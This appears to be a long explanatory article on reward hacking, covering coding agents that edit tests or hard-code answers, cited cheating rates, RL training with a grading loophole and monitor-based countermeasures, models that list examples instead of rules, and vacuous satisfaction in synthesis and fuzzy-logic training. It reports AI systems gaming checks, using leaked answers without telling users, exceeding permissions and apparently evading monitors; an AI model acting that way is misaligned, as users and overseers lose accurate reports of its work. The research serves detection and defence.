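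Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes results in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

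Zhong and colleagues had more success with some models when they let agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a person to review. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. It helped Opus 4.1 much less. Averaged over all models, allowing repeated attempts raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

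Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance. This was especially effective against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it did not stop other methods of cheating.

### Rates in 2026

Newer models still take these shortcuts, although some do so less often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report called a system card with each major release. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of its April 2026 card, gives these rates on impossible tasks:

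| Model and task | Without a warning | With an instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The coding problems may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 rates. The instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate on the screen tasks, which is another reason not to rely on wording alone.

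Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating in its training environments was at or near the lowest of any recent model. When an answer leaked into its coding environment, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, but much less often than Claude Opus 5.

A related OpenAI test measures whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task, rather than whether it is honest about tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

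Reward hacking rates differ widely between companies' models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, they ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. It also finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases the rate, which suggests that this training teaches some of the behaviour.

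### Training with a loophole

In *Steering RL Training*, researchers watched a model learn such a shortcut and compared ways to prevent it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The model earned a reward when its solution passed the tests, plus a small one for correct layout. The researchers left a flaw in the grading that let the model's answer replace the tests with its own. The prompt named the grading function but did not mention the flaw.

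Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers on new problems passed only because of the loophole. Another 14% were correct but also included an attempt to replace the tests.

This shows learning more clearly than ImpossibleBench can, because the starting rate was low and correct solutions, though harder to produce, always earned the reward too.

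Most of the countermeasures relied on a *monitor*, which labels each answer as a hack or not. The researchers used the labels to subtract from the reward of flagged answers (a *penalty*) or to leave those answers out of training (*screening*). They ran each combination three times and compared the coding results with those of a model trained without the loophole.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than the comparison model, which surprised the researchers. Screening may have done slightly worse because it still rewarded correct answers that tried to replace the tests, and those attempts became more common.

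Perfect monitors are rarely available, so the researchers also tested weaker ones. One was the perfect monitor with 10% of its labels flipped. With the penalty, hacking averaged 15% under this monitor, because one of the three runs learned the shortcut. Another monitor read the model's internal activations and was only about 80% accurate in training, but hacking stayed at 0% with the penalty.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also served as a judge. Its accuracy fell to around 50% during training, although it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, but with screening, two of the three runs learned to hack. Both the penalty and screening significantly reduced coding ability, because the judge also flagged many honest answers.

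The size of the penalty helps explain why a fairly accurate monitor can fail. The researchers set it equal to the reward for a correct answer. Call both 1, and suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time. The average rewards, leaving out the one for layout, are then:

- for a correct honest answer, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- for a hack, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- for a wrong honest answer, 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

Honest success earns the highest reward, but on a problem that the model can't yet solve, hacking still earns more than honest failure. For a monitor with accuracy a, the penalty has to exceed 1/(2a − 1) to reverse this, which is 1.25 at 90% accuracy and 2.5 at 70%. A larger penalty also reduces the reward more for honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake, which may discourage good coding.

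Screening can instead fail when a monitor removes too many answers. The few hacks that get through then make up a larger share of what remains, and the model can learn the shortcut within a few steps. At equal monitor accuracy, though, screening reduced coding performance by 2.3% less than the penalty did.

The last countermeasure was *inoculation prompting*. During training, the prompt encourages the model to exploit loopholes, in the hope that it won't do so once the prompt is removed. Results varied widely between runs, and some models kept hacking at high rates. The prompt that best protected against hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

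Some models appeared to learn to evade the monitors. In one run, the answers became unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The researchers caution that they had too few runs to be sure of the cause. Their model was also small and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger models may respond differently.

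### What stronger and hidden tests leave

Much of this happened because the tests were too weak or too exposed. Testing two more years, 1900 and 2400, would have caught both bad leap-year patches. Better tests eliminated GenProg's false repairs, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench.

But someone has to think of the right tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests that check each feature of a program separately, and held back tests that use the features together. The leading agents all scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the held-out ones. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking. However, the gap was larger for smaller models, and an agent can write each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of ability.

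Held-out tests may also add little to the detection of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to hard-code answers or edit the tests. Held-out tests improved detection only minimally. One likely reason is that an ordinary bug can fail a held-out test just as a shortcut can. A language model acting as judge, however, was highly effective in clear cases.

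However, language models used as judges miss more cheating in complicated code. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Opus 4.1 made a program give priority to an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and described the change as support for older versions. The judge accepted this explanation, although the task was to stop using that setting.

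A model can infer that it will be graded even when the tests are hidden. Anthropic found that in most of the long coding episodes at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader that its prompt had not mentioned. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases.

An agent can also search for an existing fix instead of writing one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every known answer leak from a set of hard programming tasks, and nearly every model still tried to find the existing fix. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments where the answers did leak.

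Where answers are available, they can raise scores considerably. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared models' standard benchmark scores with their scores under a stricter setup. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort setting fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. On another, SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop. Cursor no longer treats that model's standard score as reliable, because the score reflects both coding ability and access to known fixes.

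## Rule induction: listing the examples instead of stating the rule

A coding agent that hard-codes the expected test answers produces a list of examples instead of the general program the user wanted. Language models sometimes list the examples in the same way when a puzzle asks for a general rule. These puzzles come from *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules to explain examples.

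Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, describe an ILP problem as three sets of statements: background facts, positive examples and negative examples. The solver looks for a hypothesis, made of one or more rules, that together with the background facts entails the positive examples but not the negative ones. (A statement is entailed if it follows logically.) In a classic puzzle, the positive examples are eastbound trains and the negative examples are westbound trains. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give a version with two trains:

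```
Background:     has_car(train0, car0).  has_car(train1, car1).
                car_color(car0, red).   car_color(car1, blue).
Examples:       eastbound(train0).  westbound(train1).

Intended rule:  eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
Shortcut:       eastbound(train0).  westbound(train1).
```

The notation is from the programming language Prolog, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. The intended rule is that any train is eastbound if it has a red car.

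The rule and the list both give the right directions for the two trains. If a third train has a red car, the rule implies that it is eastbound, but the list implies nothing about it. ILP usually treats whatever can't be proved as false, so with the list, no new train would count as eastbound.

### A judge that compares labels

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) turned the train puzzle into a benchmark for language models, SLR-Bench. A program chooses a hidden rule, generates random trains, labels them according to the rule and writes a prompt. The test set has 50 tasks at each of 20 levels, and the higher levels have longer rules and more trains.

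The judge runs the model's answer as a program and checks that it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. This is *extensional verification*, because it depends only on the rule's extension, the set of trains the rule picks out. The 2025 paper calls the judge "perfect", and the judge does compare the labels without error, but it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, because the list has exactly the right extension.

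A list also takes much less work to produce than a rule. *ReaComp* (2026), which builds search programs for such puzzles, describes a rule as a combination of up to four of the conditions available in the task. With 50 conditions, there are 251,175 possible rules, and testing them all at 50 to 200 milliseconds each would take 3.5 to 14 hours. A language model doesn't search this way, but it still has to find the pattern to state a rule. To write a list, it only has to copy the eastbound trains from the prompt.

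Developers can also use a judge of this kind to train a model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, so developers widely use RLVR for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

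One common method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same puzzle. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard puzzle and produces seven wrong rules and one list. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 1/8, so the list scores 7/8 above average and training reinforces it strongly. A correct rule in the same group would have earned the same reward as the list.

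### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues propose a second check, *isomorphic verification*. It renames every train and car but keeps their colours, lengths and other attributes. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. The new puzzle is isomorphic to the old one, meaning it has the same structure under different names. The judge then runs the model's original answer on the new puzzle. An answer that passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one counts as a shortcut.

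A general rule passes because it contains no names. It proves that train0 is eastbound from the facts that train0 has car0 and car0 is red, and the same proof works for t1 once the names are changed. The list `eastbound(train0)` fails because the new puzzle has no train0. Listing the new names would work, but the model had to answer without seeing them.

Renaming therefore removes the reward for listing the examples without changing the reward for a correct rule, however the model words it. A judge can't just compare the answer with the hidden rule word for word, because the same rule can be stated in many ways.

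The new names should be unpredictable. The documentation for the researchers' test gives the example of renaming train0 to iso_t0. If training always used the same scheme, a model that happened to produce the new names could learn to list them too.

### Which models made lists

Helff and colleagues gave the 1,000 test tasks to 16 models or settings, with one attempt per task. The table shows nine of the 16. The middle three columns cover the 250 hardest tasks, and the "passes label check" column counts rules and lists together.

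| Model | Correct rules | Lists | Passes label check | Lists in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0% | 7% | 0 |
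| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano would have ranked first on the hardest tasks, ahead of GPT-5, if the label check had been the only test. It solved about one in thirty of those tasks when the names were changed.

Lists became more common as the tasks became harder. Helff and colleagues count 40 in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. Most came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano, which produced 37 of the first group and 331 of the second. Without it, the count still rises from about 4 to about 128. The text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* showed the same pattern. In rule induction, a harder task only adds a line to the list for each extra eastbound train.

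For GPT-5 Mini, the number of lists also rose with reasoning effort, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's table). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend extra computation on finding shortcuts instead of improving their reasoning. But the number of correct rules rose much more, from about 548 to 678 and then 795, so the extra effort mostly produced better reasoning, along with some shortcuts.

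The paper also concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models it classes as trained without RLVR listed the examples instead of stating the rule, but neither did three of the eight RLVR entries: OLMo-3 7B, OLMo-3 32B and GPT-5 Mini at low effort. The classification of OpenAI's models is also a presumption, because outsiders don't know exactly how the company trained them.

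OLMo's developers publish their training methods, which makes its results easier to interpret. OLMo-3 32B made no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, made 13. This is consistent with RLVR encouraging lists, but 13 is a small number and comes from one pair of models.

### Lists that look like rules

The lists took two forms. GPT-5 Mini sometimes wrote the eastbound trains out openly:

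```
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).
```

GPT-5 produced a version that looks more like a rule, in which the semicolons mean "or":

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); ...; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

Each named car belongs to one train, so this is the same list in another form. Renaming exposes this version too, because the cars get new names. Helff and colleagues find it especially worrying and suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts.

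A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 was following the format in the prompt. As printed in Helff and colleagues' 2025 paper, the prompt specified a rule "of the form 'eastbound(Train) :- Body.'", and GPT-5's answer has that form. A model trying to obey the format would produce the same text as one trying to hide a list. The researchers had no access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning or internals, so they couldn't tell which GPT-5 was doing.

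The open list breaks the instructions because it is a series of facts, not a rule with a body. The rule-like version has the right form and uses only permitted terms, but it has one condition for each listed train, and the prompt tells the model to aim for the fewest possible conditions in the body. The hidden rule is normally shorter, so the rule-like version usually fails this requirement. The open list does well on it, since facts have no conditions.

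The 2026 paper illustrates the task with a more explicit request, for a rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". Both lists clearly fail that request. Under the weaker wording, a list might be a reasonable last resort for a model that found no pattern and said so. Either way, the list is a shortcut, because it passes the check without providing a rule for new trains. Whether it is also dishonest depends on how the model understood the request.

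### Two copies of one model

To test whether the judge causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion weights, on SLR-Bench tasks using the standard OLMo-3 procedure for RLVR. The runs differed only in the reward, which came from extensional verification for one copy and isomorphic verification for the other. Each run took about 500 training steps and about 48 hours on 64 processors.

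The researchers recorded both scores in both runs, whichever one served as the reward. The maximum was 10. In the extensional run:

1. The two scores rose together for about 250 steps.
2. They then separated sharply. The extensional score kept rising, while the isomorphic score levelled off.
3. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points and still growing.

If each answer earned either 0 or 10, a gap of 3.5 means about 35% of the answers were shortcuts. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero.

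This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between companies' models, which differ in many ways besides the judge. It shows that a reward for correct labels can teach a model to list examples instead of stating the rule, although there was only one run of each kind and the model was small. It doesn't show that GPT-5 Nano learned to list examples this way, since OpenAI may never have trained it on such puzzles.

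A designer might also find the weakness before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the judge, or feeding it many generated answers to see which wrong ones it accepts. Including answers that list the positive examples would have exposed this gap.

### Newer models, and a different result for code

The researchers' group at the Technical University of Darmstadt keeps a public table of results, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. In July 2026 it covered 56 models or settings, and 30 of them had never listed the examples instead of stating a rule, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash was also among the 30, and it found correct rules for 80.8% of the tasks, almost as many as GPT-5, so a model can do well on these puzzles without this shortcut.

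OpenAI's models, including its open GPT-OSS family, produced 97% of all the lists, and GPT-5 Nano alone produced two-thirds. Something in how OpenAI trained these particular models probably matters more than RLVR in general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difference in coding: after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models generalized the hacking to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The leaderboard has no Claude models and none of the strongest systems of late 2026, so we can't tell from it whether the problem persists in frontier models.

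The leaderboard also weakens the claim about reasoning effort. These are the numbers of lists in 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Only GPT-5 Mini shows a steady rise. When GPT-OSS 120B went from medium to high effort, its rate of correct rules rose from 55% to 67.5% and the number of lists it gave fell from 57 to 11. Perhaps moderate effort is often enough for a model to notice that its rules are failing, and greater effort sometimes lets it find one that works.

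The closest independent test of the training result used code instead of trains. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. One was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and then with two other small models.

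The weak tests did reward wrong programs, but training did not make this more common. The rate stayed flat from the first steps through step 400 in two of the models and fell in the third. A run twice as long showed no growth either. On new tasks, the model trained with weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

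The two results are compatible if the difference depends on whether one trick works on every problem. Listing the examples passes on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to do it again. Zhang's weak tests each let through a different mistake, so a model learns little from them that it can reuse. In the largest group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were distinct. The LeetCode model that learned to replace its tests also fits this explanation, because its loophole worked on every problem. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the small size of Zhang's models may matter as well.

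### Older defences in logic programming

Inductive logic programming researchers faced the same problem long before language models, and many of their systems can't produce a list of names. Cropper and Dumančić describe *mode declarations*, which specify what a rule may contain. A designer can allow a specific colour in a rule but require a variable in place of a specific train. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes a system that requires every argument to be a variable, with attributes such as "short" written as separate conditions. A language model writes free text, so a judge has to impose such limits afterwards, though renaming has much the same effect.

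Another defence is to prefer short hypotheses. The *minimum description length* principle chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to write the data D once the hypothesis is known. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the reasoning: any regularity in data makes it possible to compress the data, and learning amounts to finding regularities. A list of examples compresses nothing. The idea is still in use. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) calls it a popular way to handle noisy examples in ILP, and reports better predictions from a related measure.

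For the train puzzle, a correct rule and a list both reproduce all the labels, so only L(H) matters. Suppose the rule has four conditions chosen from 50. There are 230,300 ways to choose them, so writing the choice takes log₂ 230,300 ≈ 17.8 bits. The list has to specify which trains are eastbound:

| Trains | Eastbound | Bits for the list | Bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 17.8 |
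| 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 37.0 | 17.8 |

With 40 trains, the rule has a clearly shorter description than the list, but with 10 the list is shorter. In the two-train example, a single fact is shorter than any rule. A length penalty therefore works only when there are enough examples relative to the rule's complexity, while renaming rules out a list of names however few trains there are.

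### Lists without names

Renaming can also miss a list of examples, because an answer can identify each example by its features instead of its name. For example, one eastbound train might be the only one with a red car in third place, and another the only one with two long blue cars. A rule that joins such descriptions with "or" contains no names, so it passes the isomorphic check, but it is still a list and would probably fail on new trains.

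Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, found similar answers from recent models. Each problem shows several small worlds of objects with properties and relations, and marks the objects that belong to an unknown category. The model must write one logical formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. The formula can't name individual objects, but models sometimes passed with long formulas that split the examples into special cases.

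Batzoglou then tested the passing formulas on five new worlds per problem, generated with the original hidden formula. A formula counted as compact if it was at most one symbol longer than the hidden one. The figures are the share of new worlds in which the formula picked out exactly the right objects:

| Model | Compact formulas | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
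| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% |
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |

Harder problems might produce both longer formulas and worse results, so Batzoglou also compared different models' answers to the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the hidden formula. Compact answers were right in 86.9% of new worlds and very long ones in 12.5%. This supports the older preference for short hypotheses and suggests combining a length limit with renaming.

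Even short formulas generalized poorly in another version of the task, which also included worlds that the formula must *not* match. GPT-5.4's compact formulas were right in only 12.1% of the new worlds they should have matched, compared with 1.9% for its longer ones. Several short formulas often fit the examples, which didn't show which one Batzoglou had used.

The same problem limits the most direct test of a rule for trains, which is to check whether it labels new trains correctly. This test would catch both kinds of list, but it would also reject a sensible rule that fits every train in the prompt and differs from the hidden rule. Adding trains to the prompt that rule out the plausible alternatives makes the test fairer and means a list has to be longer.

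## Logical rules: satisfying an implication by making its premise false

The train puzzles ask a model to find a rule. In other systems, the designer supplies the rules and the optimizer has to obey them. Many of these rules have the form "if A, then G", where A is the premise and G is the conclusion. A rule like this is false in only one case:

| A | G | "If A, then G" |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
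| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

When A is false, the rule holds *vacuously*, whatever happens to G. This is harmless unless the optimizer can influence A, in which case it can satisfy the rule by making A false, which is sometimes easier than making G true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win if no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

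### A controller that never grants a request

*Reactive synthesis* automatically builds a controller, a program that keeps responding to its surroundings, from a logical specification. Few controllers can work in every possible environment, so engineers usually write specifications of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". They want a controller that delivers the guarantees when the environment behaves normally.

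In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, the environment makes requests and the controller answers them with grants. The assumption is that the environment never stops making requests for good, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that the controller grants every request in the next time step. Now suppose the controller never grants anything:

1. The environment makes a request.
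2. The controller does nothing.
3. If the environment asks again, it breaks the rule about waiting. If it waits, it waits forever, and so it has stopped making requests.

The assumption also fails if the environment never makes a request. It therefore fails in every possible run, and the controller meets the specification without granting any requests.

A controller that issues a grant at every step also meets the specification, and it serves every request. It is as simple as the silent controller, so the shortcut is no simpler in this example, but the specification still allows it. If the designer also penalized each grant, the silent controller would score best.

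Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example in which the shortcut is smaller as well. Two robots share a maze of six cells, and double lines mark walls:

```
+-------+-------+-------+
| ours  |       | other |
+=======+       +=======+
| other |       | ours  |
+-------+-------+-------+
```

The labels show which cells each robot has to keep visiting forever. Our robot starts at the lower right and the other at the lower left. Each can move one cell at a time, and only into a free cell. The guarantee is that our robot keeps visiting its two cells, and the assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting its own.

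The robots could take turns in the middle passage, but the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy that blocks the other robot. When the other robot moves to the upper row, ours enters the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, ours parks in the middle passage. Either way, the other robot can no longer visit both its cells, so the assumption fails and our robot never has to reach the upper left. Majumdar and colleagues draw the turn-taking strategy with ten states and the blocking one with five.

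### Leaving the environment a way to behave

Bloem and colleagues describe the problem as one of scoring. Standard synthesis gives the same score to every outcome except a broken guarantee under a true assumption. They compare this with two alternatives, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
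| Fails | Holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Holds | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once the environment makes a request, the silent controller ends up in the bottom row. It gets full marks under standard scoring but the lowest mark under cooperative scoring. The error-resilient version also helps when something other than the controller makes the assumption fail. For example, a flight control system might be required to work only when there are fewer than 100 planes. Under standard scoring, it could stop serving every plane when the 100th arrived.

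Some tools already use a stricter reading of the implication. In GR(1), a class of specifications that synthesis tools can handle efficiently, the controller must keep its *safety* guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A safety property, such as a deadline, is one that can only be broken at a definite moment. The silent controller misses its deadline one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption, so it fails the stricter specification.

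But if the guarantee requires only that every request *eventually* gets a grant, there is no moment at which the controller has definitely failed. Bloem and colleagues point out that never issuing a grant then works again.

Designers can also test the assumption before building anything, by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment could meet its assumption whatever the controller did. In the request example, the test would give a warning because the controller can make the assumption false by staying silent. But the test would also reject a specification that has good controllers, and Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) also restricts the assumptions, defining them so that the agent can't make them false.

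Majumdar and colleagues put the burden on the controller. They require that after any finite history, the environment can still act in a way that meets its assumption:

beginnings of all runs = beginnings of the runs in which the assumption holds

Both sides refer to runs that are possible with the given controller. The parked robot fails this condition because once it has parked, the other robot can't reach its cells in any continuation. The silent controller fails it after the first request. The new algorithm found the turn-taking strategy for the maze, and its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Designers couldn't get the same effect by rewriting the guarantees, because a GR(1) specification applies to each run separately, while this condition depends on which other runs are possible.

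The condition leaves a gap because it requires only that some way remains open. Our robot could block the passage until the other robot made some odd sequence of moves, and then cooperate. This would satisfy the condition, although a normal robot might never make those moves.

*Model checking*, which verifies that a formula holds for everything a finished design can do, has a similar weakness. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is true of a chip that can never receive a request. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) is part of a long history of research on detecting such passes. A simple way to detect one is to replace the conclusion with "false" and run the model checker again. If the formula still passes, the conclusion did not affect the result.

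This check exposes the silent controller in the request example, because that controller satisfies even "if the assumption holds, then false". The controller that always grants fails the altered formula, as it should. The check would miss a robot that blocked on some runs and cooperated on others, because the premise would sometimes be true. Majumdar and colleagues' condition would catch that robot because the condition applies to every history.

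### How a training loss denies the premise

Researchers use logical rules to train neural networks, especially when they have few labelled examples. A rule such as "all ravens are black" helps correct the network's answers on unlabelled pictures. Gradient descent needs a rule whose truth changes gradually, which *fuzzy logic* allows by letting truth values range from 0 to 1.

Let a be the network's score for "this is a raven" and c its score for "this is black". The rule is equivalent to "not a raven, or black". A common fuzzy version of "x or y" is x + y − xy, and "not a" is 1 − a, so the truth of the rule is:

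(1 − a) + c − (1 − a)c = 1 − a + ac

The derivatives show how this responds to each score:

- for the premise, −1 + c = −(1 − c)
- for the conclusion, a

At a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the rule has a truth value of 0.73, and its derivatives are −0.9 with respect to a and 0.3 with respect to c. Training raises the truth value, so it pushes the raven score down three times as strongly as it pushes the score for black up. The premise gets the stronger push whenever a + c is less than 1.

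The imbalance grows as training continues. If training changed the two scores directly in very small steps, a² − (1 − c)² would stay constant. Starting from 0.3 and 0.1, the raven score would reach 0 when the score for black had risen only to 0.15. The rule would then be completely true, but the network would have learned almost nothing about black ravens.

### When denying the premise is right

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied this imbalance and concluded that it is partly desirable. Most things that aren't black aren't ravens either. If a network labels something a non-black raven, the likeliest mistake is the word "raven", so lowering the premise is usually correct.

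They tested several fuzzy implications on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the pictures. The rules said, for example, that two zeros are the same digit. Without any rules, the network classified 95.2% of test digits correctly. An update counts as correct if it lowers a premise that is really false or raises a conclusion that is really true. The first column of figures gives the conclusion's share of the total gradient. The next two give the correct share of the conclusion's own gradient and of the premise's own gradient:

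| Implication | Gradient going to the conclusion | Correct, conclusion | Correct, premise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − a + ac (Reichenbach) | 9% | 73% | 98% | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 7% | 93% | 96.0% |
| Gödel | 100% | 5% | none | 90.5% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 14% | 53% | 96% | 96.3% |

The Gödel implication never lowers the premise, so it can't satisfy a rule by making the premise false, but it did worse than using no rules at all because it kept raising false conclusions. The Łukasiewicz implication has the same derivative with respect to the conclusion but also lowers the premise, and it beat the baseline.

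Nearly every premise in these rules is false, because two random digits are both zero only about 1% of the time. The high share of correct premise updates is therefore weak evidence that the updates are better than random. Van Krieken and colleagues say that only a share above 99% would show this with confidence.

Their own remedy is the *sigmoidal* implication, which passes the truth of the rule through an S-shaped curve. In the ordinary version, the derivative with respect to the premise is still −1 when both scores are 0, even though the rule is already fully true. Such cases are very common and can dominate training. The S-shaped curve flattens the derivative there, so uncertain cases contribute more of the gradient.

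By the chain rule, the curve multiplies both derivatives for a given picture by the same number, so their ratio at 0.3 and 0.1 stays at three to one. Only the balance between pictures changes. The sigmoidal version matched the ordinary one in the main comparison, but with plain gradient descent it did better, reaching 97.3%.

### The digit six

When the premise is true, a network that lowers its confidence in the premise is making a mistake and may never learn the conclusion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes in MNIST and gave the network the rule that if a picture turned upside down is a 9, the picture is a 6. The nines kept their labels, so the network could in principle work out what a six looks like.

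Five existing methods for training with rules failed. One of them, DL2, satisfied the rule for 91.3% of the sixes in the test set, compared with 27.4% without the rule. But it did so entirely by not classifying the rotated pictures as nines, and it recognised none of the sixes.

Li and colleagues' method tracks how each picture satisfies the rule by giving one weight to "the rotated picture is not a 9" and another to "the picture is a 6". The weights sum to 1, and training adjusts them along with the network. With this method, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and its overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 98.8%.

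Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the test with other methods and got a different result for this one:

| Method | Rotated sixes not classified as 9 | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Li and colleagues' weights | 96.9% | 0.0% | 83.5% |
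| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| MatLP | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

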